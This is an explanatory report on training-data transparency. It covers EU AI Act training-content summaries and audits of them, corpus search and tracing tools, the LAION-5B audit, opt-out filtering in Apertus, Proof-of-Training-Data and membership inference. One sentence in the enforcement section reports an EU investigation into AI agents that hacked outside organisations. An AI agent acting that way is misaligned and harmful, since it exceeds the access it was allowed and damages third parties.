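Dataset cards are mostly voluntary, but the European Union requires a similar disclosure for finished models. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever puts it on the EU market, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it, even if anyone can download the model for free. According to the Act's preamble, the summaries should help copyright holders and others to enforce their rights, so they ought to be useful to the newspaper in the earlier example.

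Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published in July 2025. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. For models already on the market by then, providers have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

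### What providers must disclose

The template begins with general information about the provider, the model and the data. For text, the provider ticks one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The provider also gives the month it last obtained data and describes the languages covered.

The main part concerns sources, which the Commission divides into six kinds.

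| Kind of source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link; a general description of the others |
| Private datasets from third parties | For licensed data, only that a licence exists and whether it covers text, images or another medium; for other private data, the names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
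| Pages the provider crawled | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the collection period; the kinds of site; a list of the most important domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
| Anything else, such as books the provider scanned | A description in prose |

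A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data in its medium. In the last part of the template, which covers processing, the provider explains how it removed illegal content and respected opt-outs, and says whether it has signed the Code of Practice.

The domain list is the most useful entry for a website owner. It must contain the top 10% of domains, measured by how much content the provider scraped from each. If a provider scraped 5 million domains, its list would have 500,000 domains. A regional newspaper with years of articles would probably be on it, but the freelance journalist's personal site probably wouldn't. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

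The list has a large gap, however, because it covers only pages that the provider scraped itself or had somebody scrape for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web text from there can name the archive and list no domains. The waiting-list article would have reached Olmo 3 through Common Crawl.

Providers also don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources, the names of publishers that sold them licences, or the individual works they used. The Commission presents these limits as a balance between rightholders' interests and trade secrets. It recommends that providers tell rightholders who ask whether they scraped and trained on a domain that isn't on the list, but answering is voluntary.

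Open Future had proposed a stricter template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it says the Commission's template includes Open Future's categories of data source, but objects that the Commission replaced precise figures with broad ranges. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". That is fair, and the Commission would probably not dispute it, since the Act's preamble asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed".

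### From five summaries to eighty

The main audit of these documents is by Blankvoort and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and the third at Mozilla. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scores each item as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), then multiplies the score by a weight for importance.

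The checks produce two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to reflect whether someone could find the document, understand it and act on it.

When the auditors first searched, in January 2026, they found only five documents to grade, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The document for Apertus, the open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its small model Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. In March, a Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), reported that the leading developers had still published no such documents.

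The start of enforcement changed that. By 7 August the auditors had found 39 summaries. In early December their online tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, of which they had graded 64. In August the auditors found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December the tracker also included summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The summaries from the largest developers are much weaker than those from small, open projects:

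| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, a French developer of open models | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

So the threat of fines got documents published, but it has not yet made them good.

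### What the newspaper could do with them

The auditors gave Apertus full marks for its entries on public datasets, where the template asks for names and links. With that information, the newspaper could download the datasets and search them for its own web address without having to ask the developers anything.

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 contains almost no information the newspaper could use. Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on user data was missing. However, Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so the summary isn't due until August 2027, and the company never labelled this document as its public summary.

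The summary for Claude Opus 5 is a fairer example of a weak one. The auditors gave it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic (2026) filled in the entries on crawling, and some are informative. According to these entries, its crawlers respect paywalls, password protection and CAPTCHAs, and the collection period runs from March 2024 to July 2026. But Anthropic describes the sources by saying that the crawlers "may be exposed to a wide variety of content and online sources". Where the template calls for domain names, the entry starts by describing types of content.

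The newspaper can't tell from the collection period whether Anthropic fetched the waiting-list article before or after the newspaper began refusing AI crawlers. The period starts in the month the article appeared, and the refusal began four months later. The period also ends in the month Anthropic released the model, so it probably reflects when Anthropic's crawlers were running rather than which pages Anthropic trained the model on.

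The newspaper could still write to the company. On a help page, Anthropic invites people to email questions about its crawlers from an address at the domain concerned, but does not promise to tell them whether a model was trained on their pages.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. The auditors point out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet Anthropic's summaries contain no information about scraped domains. Mistral also omitted its crawler's name, which a website needs in order to refuse that crawler specifically. Other entries were too vague to rely on. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did so for that model.

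Most providers named Common Crawl but didn't identify which of its periodic releases they used. It isn't clear that they have to. The Commission gives "snapshots" of Common Crawl as an example of a public dataset, which suggests that providers should name each one. But it also tells providers not to split a dataset to get its parts under the 3% threshold, and a provider could take that as permission to treat the whole archive as one dataset. The AI Office should settle this with a sentence of guidance, because the release numbers would help website owners a great deal.

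### How much weight the grades can bear

One auditor scored each of the first five summaries, and a second then went through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this would be more reassuring if both had scored the summaries separately. The auditors also openly favor stronger disclosure. For these reasons, I would not read much into the difference between a C and a C+, though neither the scoring method nor the auditors' views can plausibly explain the gap between an A+ and a D+.

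The arithmetic is also hard to reproduce. According to the paper, a summary's overall score is the average of its section scores. For Bielik, a Polish model, the eight transparency scores average 93%, which would earn an A, but its score in the paper is 88%, a B+.

A low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a provider broke the law. The auditors treated the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward providers that volunteer more, so a company that disclosed exactly what the law requires would lose marks. This doesn't excuse the missing domain lists, which providers that crawl the web have to supply.

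The method also favours developers with simple supply chains, because the auditors leave out questions that don't apply. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, and scored 100% for transparency on both private datasets and crawled pages. Apertus also scored 100% on crawled pages, and the auditors marked the usefulness of that section as not applicable, presumably because its developers had done no crawling of their own. Most of the best-graded developers in the first round therefore didn't have to answer the question that the largest companies failed to answer, so their grades reflect how they obtained their data as well as how candid they were about it.

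Good presentation can also hide poor content. Phi-4's document scored 87% for the transparency of its format, the same as Apertus's, but 0% for transparency about crawled pages. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with 85% for the document's format and 71% for the general information in it.

The most important limit is that the auditors cannot fully check whether a summary is correct. They can compare it with other public documents, and may notice a wrong release date or a contradiction. But they cannot see a closed model's training data, so they can't tell whether its developer left out a source. An outsider can check much more of the Apertus summary, because its developers trained on public data.

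### Which summaries are missing

The tracker lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the auditors found none. The auditors rightly call this analysis preliminary.

The summaries are hard to find. Providers choose where to publish them, and *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, Maynard's separate dataset of the summaries, confirms that there is no single registry. The auditors came across several by accident. OpenAI, for instance, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

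It can also be unclear which models need their own summary. Several models can share one if its contents would be identical, and a modified version of an existing model needs one only for the additional training data. Google made 14 of the 46 models for which the auditors found no summary, but it writes summaries for broad families, so it may consider some of those models covered. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the auditors found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders don't know how the two are related, but if OpenAI made Sol by modifying Luna, it might have to publish only a short supplement, or perhaps nothing.

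In *EU AI Act training transparency*, Maynard attributes the gaps mainly to the law's staggered deadlines. The deadlines explain why many older models have no summary, but not why summaries are missing for models on the auditors' list, which the auditors say excludes models whose summaries aren't due until 2027.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) propose in *Recommendations* that the AI Office host every summary on one portal with an online form. This would be cheap, and finding out which developers have failed to publish would take a simple lookup instead of a research project.

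### Why providers hold back

Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements. Developers were reluctant to disclose their training data well before the template existed. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes this secrecy to competition, noting that OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's.

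The commercial argument has some force. A developer may spend years working out which sources improve a model, and a competitor could copy the result from a sufficiently detailed list. If the summary named a supplier of private data, competitors could buy from the same supplier. But the template already lets providers withhold the supplier, the data mix and the filtering methods. A competitor would learn much less from a list of several hundred thousand domains that doesn't show how heavily the developer used each one.

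Avoiding lawsuits is probably the stronger motive. A valid opt-out can remove the EU's permission for data mining, so a provider that lists an opted-out site gives the site's owner a reason to sue. The auditors found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

If a developer doesn't disclose its training data, a publisher that can't otherwise show its work was used may never get a ruling on whether the use was lawful. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about both training and the chatbot's answers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court of Justice that the questions about training were hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles,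 but accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer people's questions. The opinion doesn't bind the Court of Justice.

That gives providers a good reason to disclose as little as possible, but the AI Office should not accept that reason, because the law's stated purpose is to help rightholders enforce their rights.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" but suggests they were more complicated than the title implies. Mätzler's firm represents providers and describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

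The requests covered both security and copyright. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to respond.

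This approach suits missing summaries better than vague ones. A company without a summary can quickly publish one that looks like most of the others. To get a list of domains from the company, the AI Office would then have to reject a summary that is already published, which is a more confrontational step.

By October, attention had shifted to other matters. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission also opened a copyright consultation, with a deadline of 3 November, that covers the use of protected content in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). By early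 December, the Commission had announced no fine over a training-data summary.

Even strict oversight by the AI Office would not answer the newspaper's question. According to the Commission's notice, the office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a provider used any particular work.

### Disclosure outside the EU

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets. It covers some points that the EU template doesn't cover directly, such as whether the datasets include copyrighted material. It also applies to systems released since January 2022. But developers don't have to list the domains they scraped, so a website owner would learn less from a fully compliant Californian summary than from a fully compliant European one. xAI sued to block the law at the end of 2025, arguing that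 it forces companies to give up trade secrets and compels speech.

Voluntary disclosure produces similar material. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers ask developers how they acquire their data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for Claude 4, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party data, paid contractors' work, data from users who opted in and data Anthropic generated itself. It also says the crawler follows standard practice on robots.txt. This is about as informative as the compulsory summary for Opus 5, and clearer in places.

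*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI data transparency policies often fall short of their aims because governments pay too little attention to research on effective disclosure. It compares these policies with nutrition labels on food. The difficulty with training data is that a newspaper wants to know whether its own articles were used, while a food label tells shoppers about the whole product.

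### What a complete summary would leave open

If a provider filled in every field accurately and the newspaper found its domain on the list, the newspaper would know that the provider had scraped its site and trained on something from it, but not whether that included the waiting-list article, because the template requires providers to list domains, not page addresses.

The newspaper also could not tell whether the provider had ignored a refusal. It knows when it changed its robots.txt, but the summary gives only the months when crawling began and ended. The entry on opt-outs describes the provider's general procedure, which might have worked on most sites and failed on this one.

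The newspaper could learn more if the provider had used Common Crawl and named the releases. It could look up whether a release contains the article and check the robots.txt that CCBot received at the time. But a developer's filters remove most captured pages, and the summary doesn't show which ones remain, so someone would have to search the corpus itself to find out whether the article was kept.

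## Direct inspection of training corpora

When a developer publishes its training corpus, the newspaper can search it directly for the waiting-list article, but the size of the corpus makes this slow. A computer that reads a gigabyte of text per second would need almost 13 hours to go through 46 terabytes, and it would have to start again for every new search.

### How an index makes a corpus searchable

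Building an index in advance makes a corpus faster to search. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used Elasticsearch, a search engine that stores a list of the documents containing each word. To find a phrase, it compares the lists for the words in the phrase and keeps the documents where those words appear next to each other. The researchers also wrote programs that compute counts for a whole corpus, such as the number of pages per website or of duplicate documents.

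They applied these tools to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The New York Times supplied more pages to C4 than any other website, though under 0.05% of the total. The longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama was a 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social sciences from Books3, the collection of pirated books. About half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, so other copies of an article may remain after a publisher gets one removed.

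*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a fast way to search for exact wording using a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All the places where a given sentence occurs are therefore in one block of the list. A computer finds the block by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. For five trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps. The index needs seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for a corpus of that size, but it can stay on disk, so searching it doesn't require expensive hardware.

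In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a compressed index from bioinformatics that takes up 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine, and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Their website lets anyone search the Pile and DCLM-baseline corpora and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. The newspaper could paste in a sentence from its article and see within seconds whether it appears in them.

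Developers could easily provide such an index themselves. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, the open Swiss model, with less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train it.

The same team searched for 17 chemicals from a book on chemical warfare and found about three million English documents, but the highest counts were for common substances such as glycerine, so somebody still has to read the results. A search that finds nothing can also mislead, because an exact search misses a sentence if an editor has changed one word. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool for trillion-token corpora that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words, but it would probably still miss a translation or a thorough rewrite.

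### Tracing an answer back to documents

A reader may also want to start from a chatbot's answer and find where its wording came from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open OLMo models, in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing from one sentence into the next.
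2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer as a whole.

For the largest of these models, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

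A match proves that the wording is in the training data, but not that the model learned it from the matching document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool returned ten documents with the same words. The model would probably have written the same sentence if any one of those documents had been missing.

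A document can also influence a model's output without matching it word for word, because the model may paraphrase what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. Renaming a variable breaks the match wherever that name occurs. In preliminary tests on passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on how highly it ranked the true source.

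To measure a document's influence properly, researchers would have to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. Retraining is far too expensive to do for single articles, but Fan and colleagues made the comparison on a small scale for whole groups of websites. They wrote 1,000 factual questions based on New York Times articles. The model trained on everything scored 28.9%, and the one trained without sites that refuse AI crawlers, including the newspaper's own, scored 27.5%. The gap is small partly because the filter missed republished copies, and partly because models of this size answer few of the questions correctly anyway.

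### The LAION-5B case

The best-known inspection of an open dataset was a search for illegal images rather than missing consent. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022, contained more than five billion image links with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

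Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel couldn't download the pictures to check them. He used LAION's safety scores to select likely entries and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a hash (a kind of checksum) of each picture and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Resizing a picture barely changes its PhotoDNA hash. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to handle this material, helped verify the matches.

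The audit was possible only because LAION had published its links and child-protection organisations already had lists of hashes. It could not detect images that nobody had catalogued or whose links no longer worked, so the true number was probably higher.

LAION took the dataset offline immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups. At about the same time, the company Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. People who had already downloaded the dataset or the model could keep using their copies.

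LAION suffered for making its dataset public, while a company that had collected the same pictures privately would have faced no such audit. This gives developers an incentive to keep datasets closed, which is a good argument for requiring hash checks of closed datasets too. The same kind of hash would also let a registry recognise resized copies of pictures whose owners have refused consent.

### Apertus: applying new refusals to old crawls

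Apertus is the fullest attempt so far to train a large model in line with consent signals. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Much of its training text came from web crawls made between 2013 and 2024, and in most of those years hardly any sites refused AI crawlers. The developers decided to apply later refusals to the old copies too.

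*Apertus* ranked websites by how much text each supplied to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, then downloaded every robots.txt file still reachable in January 2025 from the top million English and top million non-English sites. It then applied the same rule as Fan and colleagues and removed the blocked pages from every earlier crawl. The paper reports that this cut the English set FineWeb-Edu from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens and FineWeb-2 from 47 trillion to 45 trillion.

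The developers treated a refusal of one AI company as a refusal of all of them. By their count, 82% of the English documents they removed came from sites that refused GPTBot and 18% from sites that refused Meta's crawler. Hardly any site would have named a Swiss university project, so applying each refusal only to the company it named would have left most of this text in.

The rule would have removed the copy of the waiting-list article that CCBot fetched before the newspaper's refusal, but not the partner site's reprint.

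Fan and colleagues show that it is hard to decide what counts as a missed copy. They looked for documents in FineWeb-Edu that shared a 50-token passage with the news site Medical Xpress. The filter reduced the share of such documents only from 0.702% to 0.637%. But when the researchers read some of the remaining matches, they found that Medical Xpress had republished the text from elsewhere. The documents left in the corpus may therefore have been the originals, whose publishers had not opted out.

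The filter also missed refusals on sites the developers didn't check. If they had no copy of a site's robots.txt, because the site had gone offline or was too small to make the list, they treated its text as usable. The freelance journalist could have refused every crawler on her personal website and still found her work in the corpus.

That choice makes a large difference in the next version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes adding images to the training data, some of them from MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with their images. Excluding sites known to refuse AI crawlers removed about 2% of MINT-1T, while accepting only sites in the robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. So for more than nine-tenths of the collection, the developers had no record of what the site's robots.txt contained. Other image datasets kept only the address of a hosting company,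 and the developers reported that they could not apply opt-outs to those. This is better than treating the hosting company as the owner of the images, but it still means the developers did not check whether the actual owners had refused.

An outsider can repeat much of this check. The developers released their filtering code and, for version 1.5, a list of the datasets they used, with versions and licences. An auditor could rebuild the corpus, look up old robots.txt files in Common Crawl's archive and search the corpus for pages the filter should have removed. Rebuilding all of it would take a lot of storage, but a random sample of websites would be enough to detect a serious failure. The existing search index is less useful as an independent check, because its builders also contributed to Apertus and it covers little more than half of the training text.

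Access to the training data is especially important for a model like this one. The developers excluded about 2% of tokens from the training loss, which makes the model much less likely to reproduce long passages. This protects authors against copying, but an outsider with only the finished model would have less evidence of what data the developers had used.

### Corpora built from openly licensed text

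Apertus still relies heavily on websites that never expressed a preference. Some developers use only material whose licence expressly allows reuse, or whose copyright has expired. The Common Pile, which Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues released in June 2025, contains about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents, research papers and code. Its creators accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, so they excluded works licensed only for non-commercial use.

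They tested the collection by training two models with 7 billion parameters, both called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had a similar amount of training. Comma did well on tests of knowledge and coding but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because hobby blogs and household advice rarely carry an open licence. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, scored much higher, but its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens.

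Training only on openly licensed text therefore seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly for a given amount of training, but it limits how much text a developer can use. Common Corpus, a comparable collection from Pleias, has about two trillion tokens, while the Apertus developers trained on 15 trillion. That difference matters more for a company competing with the best current models than for a university or a public body.

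An open licence is also much better evidence of permission than a missing robots.txt rule, but it is not quite consent to AI training. Someone who chose a Creative Commons licence in 2009 was probably thinking of human readers. The Common Pile also leaves out some sources because uploaders may have put open licences on other people's work.

### Proving which corpus a developer used

If an auditor searches the corpus provided by a closed model's developer and doesn't find the waiting-list article, the model may still have been trained on it. The developer could have used a different corpus for training or deleted the article before the inspection. Even publishing the corpus, as Apertus's developers did, doesn't fully solve this problem, because it doesn't prove that the model was trained on that corpus.

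Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor of which data produced a model. Their methods build on an earlier idea called Proof-of-Learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) recommends for a public trust that would license data to developers. In outline, an audit would go like this:

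1. **Commitment.** Before training, the developer gives the auditor a hash of the dataset and of the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The hash reveals nothing about the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the data or the seed.
2. **Checkpoints.** During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, along with a record of which data it has used since the last copy.
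3. **Disclosure.** After training, the auditor receives these files, compares them with the hash and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
4. **Re-running.** The auditor picks some segments of the training run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and rejects the proof if the result is too different.
5. **A memory test.** Models briefly become unusually good at predicting data they have just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data listed before it, the developer probably used something else.

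A dishonest developer could start with the finished model and invent a series of checkpoints that lead to it. It could also train on forbidden data first, then present the resulting weights as random starting weights. Committing to the seed prevents this, because the auditor can generate the real starting weights and compare. The developer could also list data it never used, which the memory test can reveal. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the known attacks on Proof-of-Learning. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

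Small additions are much harder to catch. Calculations on AI chips can vary slightly from run to run, so the auditor has to allow for small differences, and one extra article could easily have an effect too small to stand out. The auditor also can re-run only some of the training. If a developer hid data in 100 of 1,000 segments, re-running 50 segments at random would almost certainly include one of them. The chance would fall to about 40% if the data were in ten segments, and to 5% if it were in one. The method is therefore much better at ruling out the use of a whole pirate library than the use of the waiting-list article.

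Re-running 50 of 1,000 segments would take about 5% of the compute used for the original training. Saving 1,000 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model would take at least 140 terabytes, at two bytes per weight. The auditor would also need the data and the weights, which companies may be reluctant to hand over for commercial reasons. The Apertus developers have already published intermediate checkpoints, training code and data recipes, so someone with enough hardware could try to re-run part of the training, although the developers made no commitment in advance.

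### Cryptography, hardware and logs

In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh made different types of graphics processor produce exactly the same weights by calculating at higher precision and recording how to round the results. They demonstrated this on models with up to 117 million parameters. An auditor who can reproduce a segment of training exactly doesn't have to tolerate small discrepancies.

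Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to let anyone check that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs. They could remove the need to hand over the data. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on applying them to training as nascent. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, can prove that an image classifier with 10 million parameters was trained correctly. Proving each training step took about 15 minutes, but checking the proof took a fraction of a second. The small language models that Fan and colleagues trained from scratch were 150 times larger and needed about 48,500 steps each. Proving that many steps one after another would take more than 16 months at the speed Kaizen achieved on the classifier.

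Hardware could help with large models sooner. In a separate 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. Inspectors could then check whether the developer's records account for every snapshot, which would make it hard to hide an entire training run. But chip makers would have to cooperate, and inspectors would have to be able to examine the chips. Some existing chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a record of the program's inputs. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and the signature identifies the input files but not where their contents came from.

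Audit trails require much less computation and work for a model of any size, because they record what happened without repeating any calculations. In the scheme that Ojewale and colleagues propose, software adds entries to a log that nobody can later change without leaving evidence. If an engineer rewrote the entry for a corpus after a lawsuit began, an auditor could detect the change. However, the log doesn't help an auditor identify entries that were false when they were first written.

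Logs would be much more convincing if developers combined them with the first step of Proof-of-Training-Data. Before training, a developer could record a hash of each corpus in the log and give a copy of the hash to an outside body. This would cost almost nothing and would stop the developer from secretly removing the newspaper's articles before an inspection. The auditor would still need to re-run some of the training to confirm that the developer had used that corpus, but could reserve this expense for serious disputes.

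### Would confidential access be enough?

Letting an auditor inspect the data in confidence would address most of developers' reasons for keeping their corpora closed, including privacy. The Apertus filters replace email addresses, bank account numbers and IP addresses, but not names, so anyone searching the corpus for the patient in the waiting-list article might find her. The OLMoTrace developers acknowledge that their tool could expose personal information, copyrighted text and toxic content. An auditor could run the same searches privately and report only the totals.

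Confidential access also works well against misuse. People could have used a public, searchable version of LAION-5B to find illegal images. The auditors who examined the dataset needed only to report how many such images they had found and pass the links to the right organisations.

Competition needn't be an obstacle either. An auditor bound by contract could keep a developer's data mix secret, provided it didn't also advise competitors.

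Copyright is the difficult case. Publishing a corpus distributes other people's works, which could itself be unlawful. Giving an auditor confidential access avoids that problem, but it doesn't reduce developers' fear of lawsuits if the auditor can tell a copyright holder, such as a newspaper, what it found. If the auditor can't, the copyright holder learns nothing from the audit.

As a sensible compromise, the auditor could answer only narrow questions from people who can show that they control a website or own a work. A newspaper could ask whether the corpus contains a given article, when and from which address it was collected, and what the site's robots.txt contained that day. The developer would not have to reveal anything about its other sources. Few companies are likely to volunteer for this while a "yes" could expose them to a lawsuit, so a regulator would probably have to require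 it, much as courts have ordered inspections in individual cases.

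## Statistical tests on the finished model

If a developer won't let anyone search its corpus, an auditor can still test the model. The usual test is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given item was in its training data. Researchers developed it to find out whether models leak private records, and many have since proposed that authors and publishers use it to show that a developer used their work.

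Most of these tests start from the model's loss on a text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Training lowers a model's loss on the training data, so texts with a very low loss are more likely to have been in that data. The simplest test classifies every text with a loss below a set threshold as training data.

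Some texts are easy to predict even if the model was not trained on them. A press release full of stock phrases may have a lower loss than the newspaper's waiting-list article, even if the developer trained on the article and not on the press release. Auditors therefore calibrate the score against a reference model, a similar model whose developer did not use the text. Suppose the press release has a loss of 1.90 in both models, while the article has a loss of 2.70 in the reference model and 2.60 in the suspect model. The article now stands out because its loss is 0.10 lower in the suspect model, even though it is still higher than the press release's.

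Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) took calibration further in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They trained many "shadow models", some with the item and some without it, fitted a bell curve to the losses in each group, and checked which curve better matched the suspect model's loss. This worked well on small image classifiers, but for a large language model, each shadow model would require another very expensive training run.

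### Why average accuracy misleads

Two rates measure how well a test works. The true-positive rate is the share of used items that the test reports as used, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused items that it wrongly reports as used. Setting a stricter threshold for reporting an item as used lowers both rates.

Many papers have instead reported average accuracy, which can make a useless test look useful. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on half of a set of 50,000 small photographs and applied the simple loss test, which was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% had been in the training data. None of the 1% with the highest loss had been. The test was good at recognising unused photographs, but someone accusing a developer needs to show that their photographs were used.

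Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen used item scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It has a similar weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all unused items. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

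### The comparison an auditor cannot make

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that even a much better test could not prove that a commercial developer used a particular work. The newspaper would have to show that its test result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the waiting-list article, which requires knowing how the model would have behaved without it.

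Suppose the developer collected the article, removed it, and trained many models on everything else, each with a different random seed. The false-positive rate is the share of those models on which the test would still report the article as used. The newspaper cannot train even one of them because it doesn't know the other data or the training method, and it couldn't afford the computing if it did.

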